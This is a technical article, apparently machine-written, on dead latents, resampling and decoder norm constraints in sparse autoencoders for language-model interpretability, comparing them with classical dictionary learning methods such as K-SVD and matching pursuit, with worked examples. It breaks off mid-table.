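# Dead Latents, Resampling and Decoder Norm Constraints in Sparse Autoencoders, and Their Precedents in Dictionary Learning

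## What do sparse autoencoders and classical dictionary learning have in common?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing data as sums of a few reusable parts. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers developed it in the 1990s and 2000s, largely for images. Given a large collection of data vectors, such as small patches cut from photographs, these methods search for a set of directions, called the dictionary, so that each vector can be approximated by adding a few of them in the right amounts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does the same for a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for every token (word or piece of a word) of its input. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks have trained SAEs on language models since 2023, hoping that each direction will match something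 a person can name, like legal citations or DNA sequences.

Single neurons seldom match one clear concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works tolerably when few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, link this idea to sparse coding and compressed sensing, two older fields that study how to recover a long vector of mostly zeros from a short one. The explanation is now in dispute, though the dispute doesn't affect the mathematics of SAEs. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability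 company Goodfire argued that superposition was not the reason neurons in early models responded to unrelated inputs, and that most neurons in large models have a single central concept. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but in some ways overstated.

### The shared problem

Let $x$ be a data vector of $d$ numbers, and let $D$ be a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m$ is larger than $d$. Each column $d_j$ is an atom. The aim is to write

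$$x \approx D\alpha = \alpha_1 d_1 + \dots + \alpha_m d_m$$

with nearly all the coefficients $\alpha_j$ equal to zero. The list $\alpha$ is the code of $x$. A dictionary with more columns than rows is "overcomplete", and this makes the problem interesting, because such a dictionary usually offers infinitely many exact codes for the same vector.

Two dimensions and three atoms are enough to see it. Take $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1, and let $x = (3, 4)$. Then $x$ equals $3d_1 + 4d_2$, but it also equals $5d_3$, and the second code is sparser. To prefer it, one can cap the number of nonzero coefficients (the L0 form) or charge for their total size (the L1 form):

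$$\min_\alpha \|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 \ \text{ subject to } \|\alpha\|_0 \le k \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

Here $\|\alpha\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $\alpha$ and $\|\alpha\|_1$ sums their absolute values. The L1 form is easier to optimize, but it makes the level of sparsity hard to control because, as Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) point out in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, no direct formula relates the penalty $\lambda$ to the number of nonzero coefficients.

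Sparse coding finds the code for a known dictionary. Dictionary learning is harder because it must infer both the code and the dictionary $D$ from the data. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, learned a dictionary for natural images as a model of cells in the visual cortex. They noted that when the atoms overlap, the map from input to code can no longer be purely linear. In the toy example, the inner products of $x$ with the three atoms are 3, 4 and 5, so a linear readout would give all three nonzero coefficients, although one atom is enough to represent $x$. Suppressing the 3 and the 4 requires a nonlinear step.

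### The classical loop

Optimizing $D$ and the codes jointly is a non-convex problem, so descent is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. In the L1 form, however, the problem is convex in either one when the other is fixed. Classical algorithms therefore alternate between a coding step and a dictionary update step.

The coding step holds $D$ still and computes a code for every data vector. The exact L0 version is NP-hard, so in practice a pursuit algorithm approximates it. The simplest is matching pursuit. It starts with the residual $r$ equal to $x$, finds the atom with the largest inner product (in absolute value) with $r$, records that inner product as a coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, write one round as

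$$r \leftarrow r - \langle r, d_j\rangle d_j$$

and repeat it until the code has used up its $k$ atoms. On the toy example the algorithm picks $d_3$ in the first round and the residual drops to zero. The 3 and the 4 vanish because $d_3$ has already explained everything that the other two atoms were responding to. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds a refinement, refitting all the chosen coefficients by least squares after each pick, while basis pursuit solves the L1 form instead.

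The update step then freezes the codes and improves the dictionary. Put the data vectors side by side in a matrix $X$ and their codes in a matrix $A$; the error $\|X - DA\|^2$ is now an ordinary least-squares problem in $D$. Olshausen and Field took small gradient steps on it,

$$D \leftarrow D + \eta\,(X - DA)A^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The method of optimal directions, from 1999, jumps straight to the minimum, $D = XA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, instead revise one column at a time together with the coefficients that use it. They also show how close all this is to k-means clustering, which alternates in the same way between assigning each point to its nearest center and moving the centers. K-means is the extreme case in which every code has a single nonzero entry and that entry is 1.

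If the coding step were exact, no iteration could increase the error, and the procedure would converge. The pursuit algorithms used for coding are only approximate, so this guarantee can fail, though Aharon and colleagues saw convergence in all their experiments.

### The same problem as a neural network

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input after passing it through a hidden layer. In an SAE the hidden layer is wider than the input, and the training keeps most of it at zero. For a vector $x$ the version of Bricken and colleagues computes

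$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The network first subtracts a learned offset, the pre-encoder bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ then takes one inner product per hidden unit and adds that unit's own bias, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. What remains is $z$, the activations of the hidden units, or latents. The decoder multiplies each activation by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the results and adds the offset back. Training minimizes

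$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

averaged over the data, which is the L1 objective of dictionary learning up to a constant factor. Bricken and colleagues say as much: the decomposition "is not new". Even the offset has a counterpart, since classical practice often centers the data in advance, as *AbsTopK* (2025) notes, and then needs no bias.

A second design gets rid of the penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only the $k$ largest hidden activations on each input and set the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought the rule to language models at OpenAI:

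$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

TopK autoencoders use the L0 form of the classical dictionary learning problem. The trainer sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it, and no L1 term shrinks the remaining activations towards zero. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes TopK as the most popular choice.

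The pieces of the two methods line up as follows.

| Classical dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Atom: a column of $D$ | Decoder column of one latent |
| Code $\alpha$ | Latent activations $z$ |
| Pursuit: a fresh search for every input | Encoder: one matrix product and a nonlinearity |
| Dictionary update with codes fixed | Gradient step on the decoder, taken together with a step on the encoder |
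| Cap on nonzero coefficients, or L1 penalty | TopK, or L1 penalty |

The match in the fourth row is close. Makhzani and Frey derived the gradient for the decoder weights and found the same expression that Olshausen and Field had used for gradient descent on the dictionary. Makhzani and Frey's encoder performs only the first round of a classical iterative thresholding algorithm. They prove that one round is enough to identify the right atoms if the atoms overlap little enough and the true coefficients are not too unequal.

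The two methods correspond less closely in the signs of their coefficients. Classical codes may contain negative coefficients, but ReLU and the usual TopK allow only nonnegative ones, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction and its opposite.

### Two vectors where there was one

The main structural difference is the encoder. A classical atom is a single vector used for both selection and reconstruction. Pursuit compares the residual with it to decide whether to use the atom, and the reconstruction adds it in. An SAE latent uses a row of the encoder for detection, a column of the decoder for reconstruction and, in the ReLU version, a bias to set the threshold. For activations of width 512, the size that Bricken and colleagues studied, an atom has 512 numbers and a latent has 1,025.

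An SAE can also use the same matrix for its encoder and decoder. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), working in parallel with Anthropic, did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their encoder was the transpose of the decoder, so each latent had one vector plus a bias. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it, and tying the matrices halved the memory needed. Tying did no harm on the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer), but they saw some loss of performance on the activations of the MLP layers, which Anthropic was decomposing.

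Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder matrices differ, and in training the encoder rows moved away from the decoder columns. Where several latents had similar decoder columns, their encoder rows pointed in more distinct directions, so the latents activated less often on their neighbors' features. In the toy example, if latent 1 has encoder row $(1, -0.75)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, it still gives 1 on its own atom but gives exactly 0 on $d_3$. In a replication published alongside the Anthropic paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction.

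Tilting does not always work. For latent 3 to stay inactive on every positive multiple of $d_1$ and of $d_2$, its encoder vector can have no positive inner product with either atom, and its bias cannot be positive. But $d_3 = 0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2$, so latent 3 is then also inactive on its own atom. No ReLU encoder can therefore encode all three atoms correctly at every strength, though matching pursuit can. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a more general result. For inputs with up to $K \ge 2$ active features, under conditions where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible, they show that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must fall short of the best codes. This shortfall is called the "amortisation gap" because the encoder amortizes inference, meaning that it learns one function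 in advance for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of an SAE, which solves the sparse coding problem under the extra constraint that every code must be one that its encoder can return.

### Why Anthropic chose the weaker method

Anthropic's researchers tried several of the older algorithms. They call the SAE a "weak dictionary learning algorithm" and give two reasons for preferring it.

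One reason to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of pursuit is scale. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, because more data made the features look sharper and because they believed that a model trained on a large and varied corpus could not be characterized with less. Mairal and colleagues give 100,000 image patches and 200 atoms as typical numbers for classical image processing. An SAE codes a vector with one matrix product, which graphics processors compute quickly, while pursuit has to search for a code. Valentin and colleagues report typical times below a millisecond per vector with a heavily optimized matching pursuit. At a full millisecond each, coding 8 billion vectors once would take about 93 days on one machine. Makhzani and Frey had made the same argument about speed a decade earlier, on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. The argument is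 weaker for millions of vectors, because the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues, which updates the dictionary after each vector or small batch, could already handle that many in 2009.

The other reason is that Bricken and colleagues worried iterative methods might be "too strong". Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, and a language model is certainly not solving NP-hard problems between layers. A powerful search could therefore recover features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot access. An SAE encoder is built much like the model's own MLP layers, so it should recover roughly what they can. On this view, the amortization gap helps prevent the SAE from recovering features the model cannot use.

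The argument is plausible, but Bricken and colleagues offer no experiment to support it, and it conflates the strength of the method used to find a direction with whether the model can read that direction. One could learn a dictionary by search and separately test whether the model can read its directions. O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with additional layers could yield more interpretable features than the standard encoder on activations of GPT-2. This doesn't settle what the model can access, but it is evidence against treating a weak encoder as an advantage in itself. Bricken and colleagues also mention "significant issues with overfitting" in standard dictionary learning, but they give no figures.

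Sparse autoencoders inherited two engineering problems from classical dictionary learning. The first is that some columns of the dictionary go unused. In an SAE these are dead latents, which stop firing on any input during training, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. The second is that the scale of the columns is arbitrary. In the toy example, $5d_3$ and $2.5 \times (2d_3)$ are the same vector, but the second version has half the L1 penalty, so training can reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns without making the code any sparser.

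## Why do atoms and latents stop being used?

In both methods, the data can change a dictionary column only through its nonzero coefficients. A column that no input uses gets no correction, so it keeps the direction that made it useless. The methods differ in how easily such a column can come back into use.

### An atom with an empty row

Row $j$ of the coefficient matrix $A$ lists how much each data vector uses atom $j$. If the pursuit never selects the atom, every entry in that row, $a_j$, is zero. The gradient step of Olshausen and Field then changes the atom by

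$$\Delta d_j = \eta\,(X - DA)\,a_j^\top = 0$$

K-SVD refits each atom on only the data vectors that use it, so it has no data for refitting an unused atom. The method of optimal directions fails because an unused atom leaves a row of zeros in the coefficient matrix $A$, which makes $AA^\top$ impossible to invert.

An unused atom still takes part in the next search and could be selected again, since the residuals change as the other atoms improve, but in practice this seems not to happen. *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning* (Irofti, 2016) reports that once an atom fell out of use, the algorithm never used it again, and that one might as well delete it. The paper gives no counts, and its data were small image patches, but the result is unsurprising because the other atoms move towards the data at every iteration while the unused one stays where it was.

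### The gradients of a silent latent

For latent $j$ of an SAE, let $w_j$ be the encoder row, $b_j$ the bias and $d_j$ the decoder column, and let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual. The latent computes a pre-activation $p_j = w_j \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_j$ and outputs $z_j = \max(p_j, 0)$. While the latent is on, a small increase in $z_j$ changes the loss $\|r\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$ at the rate

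$$g_j = \lambda - 2\,d_j \cdot r$$

The chain rule then gives the gradients of all its parameters:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2 z_j r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_j} = \mathbf{1}[p_j > 0]\; g_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \mathbf{1}[p_j > 0]\; g_j\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[p_j > 0]$ equals 1 when the latent is on and 0 when it is off. When the latent is off, $z_j = 0$ makes the decoder gradient zero, and the indicator makes the other two gradients zero. If the latent is off on every input, all three gradients are zero on every batch.

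The encoder makes a dead latent harder to revive than an unused atom. An unused atom is compared with each new residual, but a dead latent activates only if its encoder weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$ allow it, and these have also stopped changing. If the data stay the same, the latent can revive only when a parameter it shares with other latents changes, which in a ReLU autoencoder means $b_{\text{pre}}$.

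The L1 penalty drives latents into this state. Gradient descent lowers the bias whenever $g_j$ is positive, which happens when the residual's component along $d_j$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Early in training $d_j$ is a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to almost any residual, so $\lambda$ dominates. Once these steps have pushed the latent's pre-activation below zero on all inputs, its own gradient is zero and can't raise it again.

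Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this in ReLU autoencoders trained on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They set up the training so that no latent was dead at the start, but about 80% died at the largest of four penalties, $\lambda = 0.1$.

### Two latents by hand

Suppose the data consist of equal numbers of the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be zero. Latent 1 has encoder row $(1, 1)$, no bias and decoder column $(0.5, 0.5)$. It fires at strength 1 on both inputs and reconstructs both as $(0.5, 0.5)$. Latent 2 has encoder row $(0.1, 0.1)$, no bias and the unit-length decoder column $(0.71, 0.71)$, so it fires at strength 0.1 on both.

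Latent 1 leaves the errors $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which are perpendicular to latent 2's decoder column. Latent 2 therefore cannot reduce them, and its own small output only adds error. Working through the formula gives $g_2 = \lambda + 2z_2$ on both inputs. Now train only latent 2's encoder row and bias, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1. Each step takes its pre-activation from $z$ to $0.7z - 0.015$:

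$$0.1 \;\to\; 0.055 \;\to\; 0.0235 \;\to\; 0.0015 \;\to\; -0.014$$

After four steps, latent 2 is off on both inputs and all its gradients are zero. With $\lambda = 0$, its activation would shrink by 30% per step but never reach zero, so in this example the penalty kills the latent.

The loss is now stuck as well, because latent 1 can output only multiples of one direction, and no single direction can reconstruct two perpendicular unit vectors with a total squared error below 1. With a separate latent for each input, the error would be 0.

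TopK can also stop a latent from being used, even without a penalty. With $k = 1$ and the same starting values, latent 1 has the larger pre-activation on both inputs (1 against 0.1), so TopK always sets latent 2 to zero. Latent 2's gradients are then zero although its pre-activation is positive. Simon and colleagues call such a latent "dead-by-TopK", as opposed to "dead-by-ReLU". Like an unused classical atom, it is inactive only because it ranks too low, and it would return if latent 1's pre-activation fell below 0.1 on either input. The latent at $-0.014$ cannot return this way, and it has no counterpart in classical pursuit, where atoms have no bias.

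### What the theory proves

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same end state, with latent 1 serving two features and latent 2 silent, as an example of a spurious minimum. The theory assumes that every activation vector is a sum of true feature directions of unit length, and that features are so rarely active that an input almost never contains two. The theory leaves out biases and the L1 penalty.

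Tang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pattern of which latents respond to which features, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. They call the problem piecewise biconvex because this holds separately for each pattern. A partial minimum is a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder, while keeping the pattern, cannot lower the loss. Their main result on spurious minima concerns patterns in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to two or more features. Every such pattern that an encoder can produce has a partial minimum with positive error.

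The theorem requires at least as many latents as features, so if one latent represents two features, at least one other represents none and is dead. In the proof, that latent's decoder column is all zeros, and its gradient is automatically zero.

The theory shows where training can stop but not how often it stops there. Tang and colleagues say they have no guarantee about where gradient descent ends up, and because their theory leaves out biases and penalties, it cannot describe how a latent dies under L1. It also gives a reason not to treat every dead latent as a failure. The solution they construct to recover all the true features sets the spare latents to zero, so a dictionary with more latents than the data have features should have some dead ones.

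### Latents that are dead before training

Some latents never fire even at the start. Simon and colleagues split the initial pre-activation, when the biases are still zero, into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_j \cdot x = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. If it is long compared with the spread of the data, the constant part decides everything. Latents whose encoder rows point against the mean never fire, and those that point strongly along it fire on every input. The relevant quantity is $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For roughly Gaussian data and a test on 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents dead by ReLU is

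$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share approaches one half as $\gamma$ grows, because half of all random rows point against the mean. TopK is harsher. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the same 64 rank highest on every input when $\gamma$ is very large, and the other 99.2% are dead. For AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure with $\gamma$ near 15, the TopK version of the formula gives 98%, which is also what Simon and colleagues measured. Across 454 layers of 19 models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share dead by TopK.

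This affects language models much less. Simon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with no dead latents on each language model for which they did full training runs, but these autoencoders had only 8,192 latents. Dead latents in much larger dictionaries need further explanation.

Their experiments on revival fit the gradients derived above. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the live latents shrank. Latents dead by ReLU revived far more slowly, only as fast as the shared bias learned the mean. When the researchers froze that bias, the latents dead by TopK revived as before, but those dead by ReLU never did. Some live latents also died because they fell below zero as their activations shrank, which cancelled about half of the gain from revival at $\gamma = 20$.

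Besides a long mean, low effective dimension is another geometric cause of dead latents. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of attention layers effectively occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for the residual stream. Among existing autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on the activations with the lowest effective dimension had the most dead latents. An encoder row that points mostly outside the occupied subspace gives small pre-activations, which seldom rank among the top $k$. In an extreme case, the genomic model Evo1, four of the 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance, and Simon and colleagues found 73% of latents dead at the start even after subtracting the mean.

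### When does a latent count as dead?

Nobody can check a latent on every possible input, so papers call a latent dead if it doesn't activate over some number of tokens, which varies widely. Bricken et al. used 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million vectors at 8,192 per step. Gao et al. and Wang et al. use 10 million tokens. Simon et al. use 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 for the final count.

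If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $f$, the probability that it doesn't fire for $N$ tokens is $(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$. The table shows the probability that such a latent will be wrongly counted as dead, and includes a window of 2 million tokens for comparison.

| Window | Fires once in 100,000 tokens | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
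| 2 million | under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 102 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Real text makes false alarms likelier than this, because a rare topic tends to fill one document and then disappear for a long time.

A suitable window also depends on dictionary size. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, the average latent fires on one input in 128, and Simon and colleagues found that their death counts levelled off by about 100,000 examples. With 64 of 16 million active, the average latent would fire on one input in 250,000. With a window of 100,000 examples, about two thirds of latents firing at that rate would be counted as dead. Death rates from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the windows and dictionary sizes are similar.

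### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Ideally every latent would be either meaningful or fully dead, but many were neither. In one run, the densities peaked near $10^{-5}$ and near $10^{-7}$, or one firing in ten million tokens. Almost all latents in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none were in the other group, the "ultralow density cluster". With longer training, more latents in this cluster stopped firing, and Bricken and colleagues treat the whole cluster as effectively dead. As the table shows, their own test for dead latents would have missed nearly all of those with a density of $10^{-7}$.

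In his replication, Neel Nanda found that these latents had nearly identical encoder vectors, and that a different random seed produced the same shared direction. Their decoder vectors looked random.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) proposed that these latents never developed a useful decoder direction, so nearly every firing produced a gradient towards firing less. By the formula above, each such step subtracts a multiple of $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ from the encoder row. Some neurons of the language model are only weakly active across the whole dataset, so their entries of $x$ are close to zero and their entries of $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ are close to those of $-b_{\text{pre}}$ on every token.

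Repeated subtraction builds up a weight of the opposite sign to that constant input, so the weight acts as a second negative bias. For instance, if the entry of $b_{\text{pre}}$ is 0.1, a weight of 2 lowers the pre-activation by 0.2 on every token. All latents share $b_{\text{pre}}$, so their encoder rows pick up the same component. Useful latents also have large weights on other neurons, but in the ultralow cluster those weights have shrunk to almost zero.

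The gradients also explain the rest of Nanda's finding. Bricken and colleagues initialized $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the geometric median of the data, which does not depend on the seed. A latent's decoder column changes only when the latent fires, so these latents' columns should stay close to their random starting values.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that the cluster was just latents that the L1 penalty had killed before they learned a useful direction. They confirmed some implications on larger models but asked readers to treat the note as preliminary. L1 cannot explain every near-dead latent, though. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, reports latents that fire far too rarely for its window in two variants of TopK, which need no L1 penalty. It suggests that those autoencoders had settled into poor local minima.

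### What goes with more deaths

Bricken and colleagues associated five conditions with more dead latents: a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, redundant data (many tokens from each context, or repeated passes over the same dataset), too many training steps, and the choice of optimizer. They don't measure these effects separately, but most are plausible given how gradient updates work. Large or noisy updates are more likely to push a latent below zero on all inputs. Batches of near-identical inputs also make this more likely, because the inputs can all lower the latent together. Because death is hard to reverse, dead latents can accumulate over longer training.

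Adam, the usual optimizer, can keep an inactive latent from recovering because of how it scales its steps. It divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and both averages decay while a latent is inactive. Simon and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that when such a latent briefly fires again, the update is disproportionately large and can immediately make the latent inactive again.

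By a rough calculation with Adam's standard settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), the first step after a latent has gone a long time without firing moves a weight by about three times the learning rate, compared with one learning rate per step under a steady gradient. The running average keeps moving the weight after the latent stops firing again, so a single firing moves it by about 32 learning rates in total. This total is the same however small the gradient was, because Adam divides out the gradient's size.

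## How did dictionary learning replace unused atoms before 2023?

A classical atom has no encoder, so overwriting its column in the dictionary is enough to revive it. Choosing which atoms to overwrite and what to replace them with is harder. Researchers had several ways to make these choices well before anyone trained SAEs on language models, but they seldom measured how much the choice mattered.

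### How K-SVD updates an atom

To update atom $j$ and its coefficients in K-SVD, Aharon and colleagues hold all the other atoms and their coefficients fixed and compute what these leave unexplained:

$$E_j = X - \sum_{i \ne j} d_i\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is row $i$ of the coefficient matrix $A$. The total error is $\|E_j - d_j a_j\|^2$, so the best atom and row are the pair whose product is closest to $E_j$. The product of a column and a row is a rank-one matrix, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the rank-one matrix closest to any given matrix.

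Applying the SVD to $E_j$ directly would ruin the code, because the new row would almost certainly be full of nonzero entries. Aharon and colleagues therefore keep only the columns of $E_j$ that belong to data vectors already using atom $j$. They factor this restricted matrix,

$$E_j^R = U \Delta V^\top$$

and take the first column of $U$ as the new atom. The first column of $V$, multiplied by the largest singular value, gives the new coefficients. The columns of $U$ have length 1, so the atom stays normalized. A data vector that did not use the atom before the update still does not use it afterwards.

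For example, suppose the data are the two vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, each code may use only one atom, and both vectors use the atom $(1, 0)$. The coefficients are 2 and 1, and the total squared error is 5. The restricted matrix has the two vectors as its columns, and its largest singular value is 3. The SVD replaces the atom with $(0.71, 0.71)$ and sets both coefficients to 2.12. Both reconstructions become $(1.5, 1.5)$, and the error falls to 1.

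K-SVD updates the atoms one at a time, using the coefficients revised by the previous updates. Aharon and colleagues also tried updating all the atoms in parallel from the same old coefficients. This version also converged, but to a worse solution, and it typically needed more than four times as many iterations.

The name K-SVD refers to k-means, the special case in which each code has only one nonzero entry, equal to 1. The other atoms then contribute nothing to the restricted matrix, so the best atom is the mean of the data vectors that use it. In the example, k-means would place its center at $(1.5, 1.5)$, which K-SVD stores as a unit vector and a coefficient.

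K-SVD also tends to get stuck in local minima, as k-means does. The updates alone cannot fix this, because only the coding step can assign an atom to a data vector that was not already using it.

### The replacement rules of K-SVD

Aharon and colleagues recommend in their implementation notes replacing an atom that the codes do not use "enough", relative to the numbers of atoms and data vectors. The new atom is the data vector with the worst representation, scaled to length 1. They exclude the old atom when measuring how well each vector is represented. Otherwise, any vectors that still depend on that atom would look well represented until it was removed.

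They replace near-duplicates in the same way. If the absolute inner product of two atoms exceeds a threshold, the worst-represented data vector replaces one of them.

The earlier example needs this second remedy. Suppose the dictionary has another atom that is an exact copy of $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the coding step settles every tie in favor of the original. The copy is never used, and repeating the coding step and the SVD changes nothing, so the error stays at 1. Replacing the copy with $(2, 1)$ scaled to length 1, which is $(0.89, 0.45)$, fixes this. In the next coding step, $(2, 1)$ switches to the new atom, which reconstructs it exactly. This leaves only $(1, 2)$ using the old atom, so the next update turns that atom to $(0.45, 0.89)$ and the error falls to zero.

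Aharon and colleagues say replacement works because the data vectors far outnumber the atoms and because they assume that all atoms are equally important. On that assumption, an atom that few data vectors use must be in the wrong place. They call replacement "very effective" against local minima and overfitting, but give no thresholds or figures.

The assumption held in their synthetic test, where each of 1,500 vectors combined three atoms chosen at random from 50. It is much less safe for real data. Their experiment on face images used 441 atoms to represent 11,000 patches, with up to ten coefficients per patch, so each atom would be used at most about 250 times if all were used equally often. An atom for a pattern that appears in only two patches would be used far less than that, even if it were correct. This would be a serious problem on language data, since many of the interpretable latents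 that Bricken and colleagues found fire about once in 100,000 tokens.

The claim about overfitting also depends on having plenty of data. An atom used by only one data vector can become a copy of that vector, and replacing the atom removes the copy. But the replacement also starts as a copy of one data vector, and only later coding steps can show whether other vectors use it.

### Random training vectors

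By 2009, replacing unused atoms with elements of the training set was "a common practice", according to Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) in *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding*. They write that every dictionary learning technique sometimes produces atoms that are never or very seldom used, typically after a very bad initialization, and that replacing them solves the problem in most cases. In their longer paper on matrix factorization, Mairal and colleagues specify that the elements are chosen at random. This was simpler than the K-SVD rule because it did not require finding the worst-represented vector.

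Mairal and colleagues' algorithm cannot update an atom that no code has ever used. It divides each atom's correction by the sum of that atom's squared coefficients over all the data so far, which is zero for such an atom. Their convergence proof assumes that the average of $\alpha\alpha^\top$ over the codes $\alpha$ has no eigenvalue near zero, which rules out permanently unused atoms. They report that this assumption holds in practice after a few iterations if the dictionary starts from something reasonable, such as a few training vectors.

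For harder cases with a strong penalty, they suggest starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it gradually, although they did not do this themselves. This should help because, in an optimal L1 code, an atom gets a coefficient of zero on any input where its inner product with the residual is smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value. A badly placed atom's inner product rarely reaches a large $\lambda$, but it may reach a small one often enough for the atom to move towards the data before $\lambda$ rises.

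Random replacement is also built into scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. The source code, which can be read in Debian's *_dict_learning.py*, applies the following steps to each atom during a dictionary update:

1. Check whether the sum of the atom's squared coefficients exceeds $10^{-6}$. If it does, update the atom normally.
2. If it does not, pick a random data vector and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to 1% of the vector's own.
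3. Overwrite the atom with the result and set its current coefficients to zero.
4. If the new atom is longer than 1, scale it back to length 1.

A comment in the code describes the threshold as arbitrary but consistent with SPAMS, Mairal's library. The noise is there because the coding problem would be ill-conditioned if two atoms were copies of the same data vector. In verbose mode, the program prints how many "unused atoms" it has "resampled", the word SAE researchers later used. A later version of the file on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, has the same rule.

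The library's two learners apply the threshold differently. The batch learner recomputes the sum from the current codes, so it replaces an atom as soon as no code uses it. The online learner carries the sum over from earlier batches. If an atom was used early and then stopped being used, its sum can stay above $10^{-6}$ for a long time, while updates keep fitting the atom to old codes. The online rule therefore mainly replaces atoms that were never used, which fits the view of Mairal and colleagues that bad initialization is the usual cause of unused atoms.

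### Does the choice of replacement matter?

In 2016, Irofti directly compared replacement strategies on 2,048 random patches of 8×8 pixels from a standard image database. Each code could use up to eight atoms. Every run lasted 50 iterations, and the results are averages over ten runs.

The experiment covered four algorithms: K-SVD, AK-SVD, SGK and NSGK. AK-SVD is a faster approximation of K-SVD that replaces the full SVD with a single step of an iterative method. SGK keeps the coefficients fixed and refits only the atom by least squares. NSGK does the same but also accounts for how the dictionary and codes have changed since the previous iteration.

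Irofti ran each algorithm with four ways of handling unused atoms. The first left them alone, and the second replaced them with random columns. The third replaced each unused atom with the worst-represented patch as soon as the update reached it. The fourth updated all the atoms first, then replaced the unused ones in bulk with the worst-represented patches. The table gives the final root-mean-square error for K-SVD and NSGK.

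| Algorithm and number of atoms | No replacement | Random column | Worst patch, during update | Worst patches, in bulk after update |
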